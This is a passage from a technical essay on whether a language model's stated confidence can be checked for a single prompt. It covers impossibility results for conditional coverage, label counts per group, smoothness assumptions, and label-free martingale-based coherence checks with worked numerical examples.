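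When x is the question alone, η(x) is the share of the model's replies that are right. If the model samples its replies, anyone who knows the answer can measure this share by asking the question 1,000 times, without assumptions about other questions. But the user doesn't know the answer, and has one particular reply, which is either right or wrong.

In the pneumonia question, both the reply and the patient's condition are uncertain. Different patients could have the symptoms the message describes, and η(x) is the share of them who have pneumonia.

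The value of η(x) therefore depends on what we include in x. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in only 60% of samples. Suppose it also gets 90% of all questions about capitals right, but only 70% of those about countries whose capital isn't their largest city.

| Information in x | η(x) |
|---|---|
| The question and the reply "Canberra" | 100% |
| The question | 60% |
| The question is about a capital that isn't the country's largest city | 70% |
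| The question is about a capital | 90% |

All four probabilities are correct for the same reply, each under a different description. A confidence of 70% matches only one of them, so a tester has to say which description to use.

For image classifiers, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) similarly consider it reasonable in *T-Cal* to treat the label as fully determined by the image in some collections of photographs. The only randomness is then in which image is drawn, and the true probability at a given confidence is the share of images with that confidence that belong to the class.

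### The impossibility theorem

Statisticians proved the basic result for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of outcomes that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build them. In its simplest form, it fits a model to half of the data, measures the model's errors on the other half, and makes the range wide enough to cover, say, 95% of those errors. If new cases come from the same distribution as the data, the ranges contain the true outcome at least 95% of the time on average, however bad the model is.

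Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. Such statements could be right for 95% of all patients but never for those under 25, provided that these patients make up no more than 5% of the total. A patient would prefer a guarantee for people with exactly the same characteristics:

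P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 0.95 for almost every x, whatever the distribution of the data.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee, for each input x, that the prediction set C(x) contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. If the outcome can be any number, C(x) must have infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. The theorem assumes that the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution, that the data are finite, and that inputs practically never repeat.

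Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof, which is easiest to follow for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose a method outputs a set of labels for each input, and is valid if the set for every input includes the true label at least 95% of the time. Suppose also that an input x₀ has no chance of appearing in the labelled data, and that two worlds differ only at x₀, where the answer is always right in one and always wrong in the other. The data look the same in both worlds, so the method must treat x₀ the same way in both. To be valid in both, its set for x₀ must include "right" at least 95% of the time and "wrong" at least 95% of the time, so on average it contains at least 1.9 of the two labels. A method that ignored the data and listed both labels 95% of the time, and neither label otherwise, would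 also be valid and would average exactly 1.9.

For numerical outcomes, the outcome at x₀ in the second world is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. The set must cover 95% of that range on average, and the range can be arbitrarily wide, so the set's expected length is infinite.

Labelled data alone can't confirm that a prompt will behave at least somewhat like similar prompts. This is an assumption, though nobody seriously doubts it.

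### Probabilities instead of prediction sets

Coverage of a prediction set differs from calibration of a probability. A prediction set with guaranteed 95% coverage must be {right, wrong} both for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and for one with a 90% chance, so it doesn't help a user tell the two answers apart. For this reason, Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, argues for estimating the probability itself when yes-or-no outcomes are noisy.

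An interval for η(x) has a similar problem, even if it only has to contain η(x) for 95% of inputs on average. In one possible world, every answer is a coin toss, so η(x) is 0.5 everywhere. In another, each input has a fixed outcome, right for half the inputs and wrong for the rest, with no pattern. If no input occurs twice, the data look the same in both worlds. In the second world η(x) is the outcome itself, so the intervals must contain the outcome 95% of the time. An interval that leaves out 0 or 1 misses the outcome at least half the time, because nothing predicts it. At least 90% of the intervals must therefore run from 0 to 1. The method has to return equally wide intervals in the coin-toss world, where the single value 0.5 is correct.

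*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) extends this result to calibration. The paper first shows that a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if the inputs can be divided into cells so that f(x) is the share of positive outcomes in the cell containing x. With a single cell, f(x) is the overall accuracy. If every input has its own cell, f(x) = η(x). Calibrating a model therefore means choosing the cells and then estimating the share in each.

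Some popular recalibration methods leave too few outcomes in each cell to estimate their frequency. Platt scaling and temperature scaling apply a strictly increasing function to each confidence, so inputs with different confidences still have different confidences afterwards. If confidence varies continuously, almost every value has at most one outcome. Gupta and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can guarantee calibration for every model and distribution, even as the data grow without limit. These methods can still work well for some distributions.

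Even the reliability diagram needs an assumption. Lee and colleagues prove that if accuracy can be any continuous function of confidence, no test can reliably detect a calibration error of 0.1, however large the sample. In the worst case, a test with a 5% false alarm rate misses the error at least 95% of the time, so it does no better than rejecting 5% of models at random. This happens because a model can alternate between overconfidence and underconfidence over such small changes in confidence that the errors cancel within every bin.

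*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) rules out such cases by assuming a limit on either the total rise and fall of the accuracy curve or its steepness. This assumption is fairly mild because the curve depends on only one variable, confidence. If accuracy changes by at most a fixed amount per point of confidence, the test by Lee and colleagues works, but halving the smallest error it can detect takes about six times as many answers.

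### Prompts that repeat

Prompts are strings of text, so there are finitely many possible prompts of a given length, and some prompts repeat. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that valid intervals for η(x) shrink as data accumulate if there are finitely many inputs. For example, a form with five yes-or-no questions about symptoms has 32 possible inputs, and with enough completed forms we can count the diagnoses for each.

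Free text has far more possible inputs. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show how the width of the intervals depends on the number of inputs. Let n be the number of labelled examples and M the number of distinct inputs needed to account for most of the probability. If M is much larger than n², almost no input appears twice and the intervals can't shrink. If M is much smaller than n², their smallest possible width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 10,000 labelled prompts, the boundary is around 100 million distinct prompts.

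The square appears because the method needs pairs of outcomes for the same prompt. With one outcome per prompt, we can't tell whether the Brier score of 0.1875 in the opening example is all noise or all grouping loss. If each prompt has two independent outcomes, with residuals r₁ and r₂, the expected value of r₁r₂ is (η(x) − f(x))². Averaged over prompts, this is 0 if the score is all noise and 0.1875 if it is all grouping loss. A sample of n prompts contains about n²/2 pairs, and if all M possible prompts are equally common, each pair has a 1/M chance of being the same prompt. Repeats therefore start to appear when n² is about as large as M.

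Lee and Barber start with a guess for every input, such as the model's confidence. They use the repeated inputs to bound the average error of these guesses, then put an interval of the same width around each one, cut off at 0 and 1. So even an input missing from the data can get a short interval. But the guarantee is an average over inputs, so up to 5% of the intervals may be wrong, and a user cannot tell which.

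### Labels per group

When prompts don't repeat often enough, the tester has to group them. Barber and colleagues prove that guaranteeing coverage for every group above some minimum size is hardly easier than guaranteeing it for every input. Suppose we want 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to build prediction sets with 99.5% overall coverage, because even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would be at most 5% of its cases. These sets are very wide, but no method can do essentially better.

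A guarantee for every group is difficult because some groups consist of people who have nothing in common except that the method fails for them. Barber and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to a chosen class of groups, such as patients within some distance of a given point. How hard the guarantee is to achieve then depends on how complex the class is. Multicalibration also uses a chosen collection of groups.

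For a single group, the number of labels needed to detect an error of size Δ near an accuracy of p is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / Δ²,

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the error. With p = 0.75 and Δ = 0.10, this gives 147.

| Error to detect near 75% | Labels per group | Labels for 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 150 | 150,000 |
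| 5 points | about 590 | 590,000 |
| 2 points | about 3,700 | 3.7 million |

These figures don't allow for multiple testing. With 1,000 groups, a perfectly calibrated model would fail about 50 of the tests by chance. Detecting a 10-point error while keeping even one false alarm unlikely takes about 450 labels per group instead of about 150. Each group also needs its own labels, so if a group makes up one prompt in a thousand, finding 150 examples of it by random sampling means labelling about 150,000 prompts.

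Reporting only a few confidence levels is a simple way to form groups. If a model reports only 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, it has ten cells. For B cells, Gupta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α, the observed share in every cell is within

√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

of the true share, where N is the number of labels in the cell and V is the variance of their outcomes. For ten cells and α = 0.05, a cell with 75% accuracy needs about 560 labels before this bound falls to 10 points. This is more than the 150 above because the bound covers all ten cells at once and holds for any distribution. It still says nothing about how much η(x) varies within a cell.

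### The price of smoothness

Instead of fixed groups, the tester can assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities, and average the outcomes within a distance h of the prompt. Zhao, Jiang and Qi analyse a version of this for prediction sets. With T labelled examples in d dimensions, the error in coverage at a chosen input is of order

hˢ + √(log T / (T hᵈ)).

The first term is the bias from neighbours that differ from the input, and the second is the noise from having too few neighbours. The number s describes how smooth the relationship is. With the best choice of h, the error is of order (log T / T)^(s/(2s + d)). Lee and Barber give the same rate, apart from the logarithm, for intervals around η(x).

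At s = 1, the probability changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. To halve the error, we have to halve h, which leaves 1/2ᵈ as many examples in the neighbourhood. We also need four times as many neighbours to halve the noise. The dataset must therefore grow by a factor of 4 · 2ᵈ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times as much |
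| 5 | 128 times |
| 10 | about 4,100 times |
| 20 | about 4.2 million times |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared prompts by 128 numbers to map δ(x), and with that many dimensions the factor would have 40 digits. This is a worst case, and the effective dimension may be much smaller if only a few features of a prompt affect the error. The local tests that use a simulator also depend on similar inputs, but a simulator can produce more of them without anyone labelling them.

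Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, obtain the same rate for the quantiles of a numerical outcome, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that no method can do better under this assumption, and that without it convergence can be arbitrarily slow. In their view, this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns a much stricter guarantee from finite data. Their own guarantee is only that the error is small on average and approaches zero as the data grow.

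The tester can't simply use the data to find out how smooth the relationship is. Lee and Barber note that intervals of the best length are possible only if the degree of smoothness is known. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) reports that several localised forms of conformal prediction also assume smoothness in the input.

For language models, whether the smoothness assumption is plausible depends on how we measure the distance between prompts. "Is 7,917 prime?" and "Is 7,919 prime?" differ by one character, but a model that answers yes to both is right only about 7,919. Adding "no" before "fever" barely changes the wording of a medical question, but it can change the diagnosis. Smoothness would be more plausible for a representation that puts such prompts far apart, but someone has to choose or train that representation.

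### What a check on one prompt can be conditional on

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) describes the full input-conditional check in terms of test functions. The confidence f(X) is right at almost every input X if and only if the average of w(X)(Y − f(X)) is zero for every function w. If w is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this tests average confidence in that group. If w fades with distance from a prompt, it tests confidence near that prompt. With finite data, the tester can use only some of these functions, and the choice strongly affects which errors the test can detect. Using more functions adds estimation error, and finding no miscalibration doesn't prove that there is none.

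For the patient with a fever and a cough, suppose a tester has 1,000 earlier messages with confirmed diagnoses, and the model reported 70% for each. The results might look like this:

| Neighbourhood | Messages | Had pneumonia | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about a possible chest infection | 1,000 | 68% | 1.5 points |
| Fever and cough | 200 | 60% | 3.5 points |
| Adults with fever and cough for three to five days | 30 | 47% | 9 points |
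| Exactly the same words | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

The model's 70% is about right across all the messages, 10 points too high for those that mention a fever and a cough, and about 23 points too high for the narrowest group with any data. The narrower groups resemble the patient more closely, but their estimates are less certain. None of these figures is the error for this patient, who may differ from the others in relevant ways.

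Gupta and colleagues note that their guarantee also holds for any given test input, because the bounds cover all the cells at once. For the patient, though, it would still be about the average outcome in the cell. The guarantee also requires the labelled cases to come from the same distribution as the new ones. If the labelled messages came from hospital staff and the new ones come from people at home, the tester has to weight each labelled message by how much more common its kind is among the new ones. They prove that this works if the weights are known and bounded and the outcome probabilities for each input stay the same. Their error bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights, so weights between 0.5 and 2 would make it 16 times as large.

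In practice, a check "conditional on a deployment input" is conditional on a neighbourhood of inputs that someone chose. Anyone reporting the result should describe that neighbourhood, state how many labels it contains and give a reason to believe that the deployment input is typical of it. That reason has to come from knowledge of the subject or the model, because the labels are all for other inputs.

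## Checking one prompt without knowing the answer

Posterior SBC needs no labels because it tests whether a program's answer for one dataset agrees with the answers it gives after simulating more data. The closest counterpart for a language model works on a single prompt. It adds the model's own samples to the prompt and has the model predict again. The samples contain no new information about the world, so on average they should leave the prediction unchanged.

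### The martingale property

We can try the idea on the coin that landed heads seven times in ten tosses. With a uniform prior, also called Beta(1,1), the probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 0.667. Now let the program generate that toss itself. With probability 8/12 it generates heads, and its prediction for the following toss rises to 9/13. With probability 4/12 it generates tails, and the prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

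(8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 104/156 = 0.667.

A quantity that moves at each step but not on average is a martingale. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define the martingale property of a model as

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1,

where z₁ to zₙ are the observed data and the later Zs are the model's own samples. Given the ten tosses, the model must assign the same probability to heads on the 11th toss, the 12th and the 50th.

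A Bayesian program that models the tosses as independent has this property because it treats their order as irrelevant (exchangeability). In any model that generates tosses one at a time, the probability of heads on toss 12 is the average of the predictions for toss 12 over the possible results of toss 11, by the law of total probability. If the model is also exchangeable, tosses 11 and 12 have the same probability of heads given the data, so the average prediction for toss 12 equals the prediction for toss 11. Conversely, by a theorem of de Finetti, a model that treats every order of an endless sequence as equally likely behaves as if it had a prior over θ.

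A model without this property might predict 0.70 after the ten tosses, then raise its prediction by 0.05 after each heads it generates and lower it by 0.05 after each tails. Since it generates heads more often, its next prediction averages 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.72. The prediction has drifted towards heads without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

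The property does not depend on the choice of prior. For a Beta(a, b) prior, let k be a plus the number of heads and s be a + b plus the number of tosses. The prediction is k/s, and after one generated toss it averages

(k/s) · (k + 1)/(s + 1) + (1 − k/s) · k/(s + 1) = k/s.

A Beta(50,50) prior, which expresses strong confidence that the coin is nearly fair, gives 57/110 = 0.518 before the generated toss and 0.518 on average after it. This prior passes the check, as Beta(1,1) does, although their predictions are 15 points apart. Which prediction is closer to the truth depends on where the coin came from, and the check uses no information about that. Posterior SBC failed to detect a mistyped prior variance for the same reason.

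Much cruder programs also pass. A program that always predicts 0.9 passes because its prediction never changes. A program that predicts the observed share of heads passes too. After seven heads in ten tosses, it predicts 0.7. If it then generates a head, its prediction rises to 8/11, and if it generates a tail, its prediction falls to 7/11. Weighted by the program's own probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, these average 0.7. After ten heads in ten tosses, the same program gives heads a probability of 1, so it generates only heads and still passes.

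### Recovering a posterior from predictions

If the program keeps adding tosses to its own data, the share of heads converges to a limit. The limit differs from run to run because the early tosses differ. With the Beta(1,1) prior, the limits have a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and their distribution is exactly the posterior for θ. With Beta(50,50), the mean is 0.518 and the standard deviation is 0.05.

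This method is called predictive resampling, and the distribution of the limits is the martingale posterior. According to *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025), the martingale posterior is the same as the ordinary posterior if the predictions are exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) describes the approach as Bayesian inference in reverse, because it starts from the predictions and leaves the prior implicit. The approach suits a language model, which provides predictions but no prior.

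The spread of the limits also provides information that a single prediction does not. A model that always predicts 0.667 gives the same probability for the next toss as the Beta(1,1) program, but its limits don't vary because more tosses never change its prediction. Falck and colleagues use this spread to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that more data could remove.

### What has no counterpart

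| Posterior SBC | Check on a language model |
|---|---|
| Observed dataset | The prompt |
| True value drawn from the posterior | No direct counterpart, though the limit of a long run could serve |
| Simulated dataset | Samples that the model adds to the prompt |
| Refit to both datasets | A new prediction from the extended prompt |
| Likelihood that connects the true value to the data | No counterpart |
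| Rank of the true value | Average change in the prediction |

A full rank test built from long runs cannot detect incoherent predictions if the model under test is also the simulator. Suppose the model generates 1,000 tosses and we treat the share of heads as the true value. We then keep only the first ten generated tosses and have the model complete the run again many times from there. The original completion and the new ones are all draws from the same distribution, so the rank of the original share is uniform for every model, however incoherent its predictions are.

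Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*. If you take the difference at each step between the token the model sampled and the probabilities it had assigned, the running total of these differences is a martingale. This holds for any model that samples from its own probabilities, so checking it can't reveal an error either. The property that Falck and colleagues test can fail, because it adds a requirement from outside the model, namely that the order of the tosses doesn't matter.

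### Coins, numbers and a new disease

Falck and colleagues motivate their test with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have finished treatment. The company running the trial has a language model generate the other 50 results to help it decide whether to stop early. The decision should not depend on whether the model generates the result for patient 51 or patient 100 first.

The experiments used three kinds of data: coin tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, normal draws with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1, and records of a fictional disease. Half of the patients had a fever. The disease affected 70% of those with a fever and 30% of the others. Each prompt stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed, which makes their order irrelevant. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

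For the coins and normal draws, the prompt contained n = 20, 50 or 100 observations, and the model continued it 200 times with either n/2 or 2n samples. One statistic was the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. If 66% of the tosses in the first halves were heads and 71% in the second halves, this statistic would be −0.05. The other statistic tested whether a sample was more closely related to the next one than to later ones, as happens when a model tends to repeat itself. Both were compared with the 95% range for a Bayesian model that generated the same number of samples.

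On coin tosses, most models stayed within this range for the short continuations. The main exceptions were GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3. Failures were more common at 2n samples. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generated ten times as many tosses as they had seen, the results drifted steadily towards 1, the code for heads. The normal draws were harder. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 samples, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the disease records.

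In the exceptional setting, GPT-3.5 passed both checks with predictions that no Bayesian model with the stated likelihood could have produced. Its samples had a variance of only 0.71, while such a model would have given at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance of the draws.

Failures on long continuations are less surprising than failures on short ones. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance of going wrong at each sample will probably go wrong eventually. If that chance is 1%, the model goes wrong in 22% of 25-sample continuations and 63% of 100-sample continuations. The researchers therefore kept most continuations short and removed outliers.

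They also report that replacing the reference prior Beta(1,1) with Beta(1,11) changed the acceptable range for 50 tosses by only about 0.0001. But after 25 heads in 50 tosses, the two priors give predictions of 0.50 and 0.42. Because the test is so insensitive to the reference prior, a failure can't be blamed on the choice of prior, but this also confirms that passing is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

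Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that it is not exactly Bayesian, but they measure how much worse the models predict the next coin toss than an exact Bayesian would. They first mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions. With 256 tosses in the prompt, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as from predicting 58% for a fair coin, and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. Chlon and colleagues also prove that a model whose predictions vary a lot with the order of the examples can't have a very small loss on average.

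So a model can fail the martingale test and still predict fairly well. *TabMGP* (2025) similarly argues that models for tabular data do not need the martingale property to produce useful uncertainty estimates. Its estimates came from a transformer not designed to satisfy the property exactly, and they often matched or surpassed those of classical Bayesian inference. *Position* (2026) adds that the results of these tests can depend on the prompt's wording.

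The models that Falck and colleagues tested are also old. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that newer models still violated Bayes' rule when they had to answer immediately, but did much better when they could reason first. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B's probabilities in the game 20 Questions stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

### Repeated answers to one question

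Users rarely ask a language model to continue a list of coin tosses. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply predictive resampling to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Their prompt asks the model for a list of 100 answers to the same question, each drawn from the model's probabilities for the options. After each answer, they read off the probability the model assigns to each option letter for the next answer.

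On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with five options, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. The martingale property requires a stable average, so the early shift violates it. The later stability doesn't prove that the property holds, because individual runs can still move in predictable directions while their average stays constant.

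Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They seeded the list by asking the question several times with an ordinary prompt and putting those answers at the start. They also fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones, without using any correct answers. Fine-tuning reduced drift more than seeding did, and combining the two reduced it the most.

If coherence led to calibration, the calibration error should have fallen along with the drift. The table gives the expected calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B. AI2-ARC consists of school science questions, and TinyMMLU is a 100-question version of MMLU.

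| Source of the probabilities | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| Resampling without seeds | 0.127 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Resampling with five seeds | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seeds | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

Five seeds reduced drift on all three benchmarks. On TinyMMLU, the calibration error was 0.128, lower than with the ordinary prompt (0.246) or resampling without seeds (0.176). On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.197, higher than with the ordinary prompt (0.107) or unseeded resampling (0.127). Fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.067 on CommonsenseQA, but on TinyMMLU the fine-tuned model did worse than the original with the same number of seeds. Across all eight combinations of model and benchmark, including those with two OLMo models, adding five seeds to the resampling lowered the calibration error in five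 and raised it in three.

Some of these differences may be noise, because CommonsenseQA and AI2-ARC each contributed only 200 questions. With that few questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose answers were spread evenly over ten bins would show a calibration error of about 0.07 by chance alone. Still, the results don't support the idea that less drift reliably means better calibration, and Kim and colleagues conclude the same.

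The accuracy results are even clearer evidence that a stable prediction can be wrong. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 78% of the questions correctly with the ordinary prompt. With unseeded resampling, its probabilities settled, but often on the wrong option, and it answered only 50% correctly. Seeding the resampling brought accuracy back to 78%.

The test's meaning is also less clear here than for coins. A new toss is evidence about the coin, so a prediction should respond to it, but a model's own guess is not evidence about the right answer to a question, so its probabilities shouldn't change in any run. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 0.6, raises it to 0.8 after writing C, and lowers it to 0.3 after writing anything else. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the model passes, even though its own guesses move its confidence in C by 20 or 30 percentage points.

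The prompt for Llama includes an instruction to draw each answer independently and ignore the earlier ones. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have no drift, whatever probabilities it started with, so the drift partly measures how well the model follows the instruction.

### The Martingale Score

For the patient with a fever and a cough, a more natural check would use simulated evidence instead of repeated answers. Suppose the model reports a 70% chance of pneumonia. We then ask it to simulate a chest X-ray result, and it produces a shadow on the lung in 60% of samples and a clear image in 40%. If it reports 95% after a shadow and 50% after a clear image, the average is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, which doesn't match the original 70%. Reports of 90% and 40% would average 70%. This version doesn't need exchangeability, because all the reports concern the same patient.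 A model can fail the check because the percentages it writes in different prompts don't have to be consistent.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the model's own reasoning in place of the X-ray. A second model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and estimates the probability of a "yes" answer before and after each step. If the reasoning is unbiased, the initial belief shouldn't predict the direction of the change. He and colleagues fit the regression

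Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b_prior + error,

where b_prior is the belief before the step and Δb is the change. The Martingale Score is the estimate of β₁. Suppose beliefs of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% change to 14%, 38%, 62% and 86%. The score is then +0.2, because each additional 10 points of initial belief adds 2 points to the change. A positive score means that reasoning tends to reinforce the initial view, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

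The study covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, system prompt and topic had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores.

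Each score pools more than 100 questions, so this is an averaged check. He and colleagues say that it is hard to tell a justified change from a biased one in a single example. Pooling also lets errors cancel, as in prior SBC. If reasoning reinforces the initial belief on half of the questions and weakens it equally on the other half, the score can be zero. The score is also zero if every belief rises by 10 points, because β₀ absorbs a constant shift, even though this violates the martingale property. To check one prompt, a tester could run the reasoning many times on the same question and compare the average final belief with the initial one. If the final beliefs had a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 runs would estimate their average to within about 2 points.

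The sampling method makes the positive scores harder to interpret. He and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely token nearly every time. Suppose a coherent model has a belief of 60%. It starts with a supporting argument 60% of the time, which raises the belief to 70%, and with an opposing one 40% of the time, which lowers it to 45%, so the average stays at 60%. If the choice depends on one token, a temperature of 0.1 raises the share of supporting arguments from 60% to 98%, and the average belief after the step rises to almost 70%. The model then appears entrenched because it is no longer sampling from its own probabilities. Low temperature can't fully explain the positive scores, though, because He and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash at a temperature of 1.0 and its nine chain-of-thought scores were also positive.

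### Coherence and calibration

A failure of the martingale property proves incoherence only if the order of the observations is irrelevant and the prompt makes this clear. The model must also sample from its own probabilities and be unable to distinguish its samples from the real data. GPT-4's chat interface labels the model's own text, so Falck and colleagues called the model separately for each sample and moved the result into the user's part of the prompt.

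When these conditions hold, a failed check reveals an error on this prompt without any labels. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.67 on the next toss and 0.77 on the 50th. Given the observed tosses, the true probability is the same for both, so at least one prediction is wrong by five points or more. But the check doesn't show which one, and the prediction for the next toss, which is the only one the user sees, may be correct.

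A pass is weaker evidence if the model can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. If a model gives 0.6 and 0.5 to the only two possible outcomes, a bettor can sell it a $1 bet on each for $0.60 and $0.50, collect $1.10 and pay out $1. When the questions were in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed such a guaranteed loss for almost every combination of model and probability rule. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A model that has just written 60% for one outcome can write 40% for the other without any better idea of which will happen. In the patient example, the tester should therefore ask for the probability after each imagined X-ray in a separate chat.

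A model's probabilities can be perfectly coherent across separate chats and still be wrong for the patient. *From Prompts to Posteriors* describes calibration as an external criterion, independent of coherence. A model that applied Bayes' rule without error but used the emergency department's base rate for a patient in the general practice would pass the X-ray check exactly. Generating more X-rays would not reveal the error, because the model would simulate them with the same wrong base rate.
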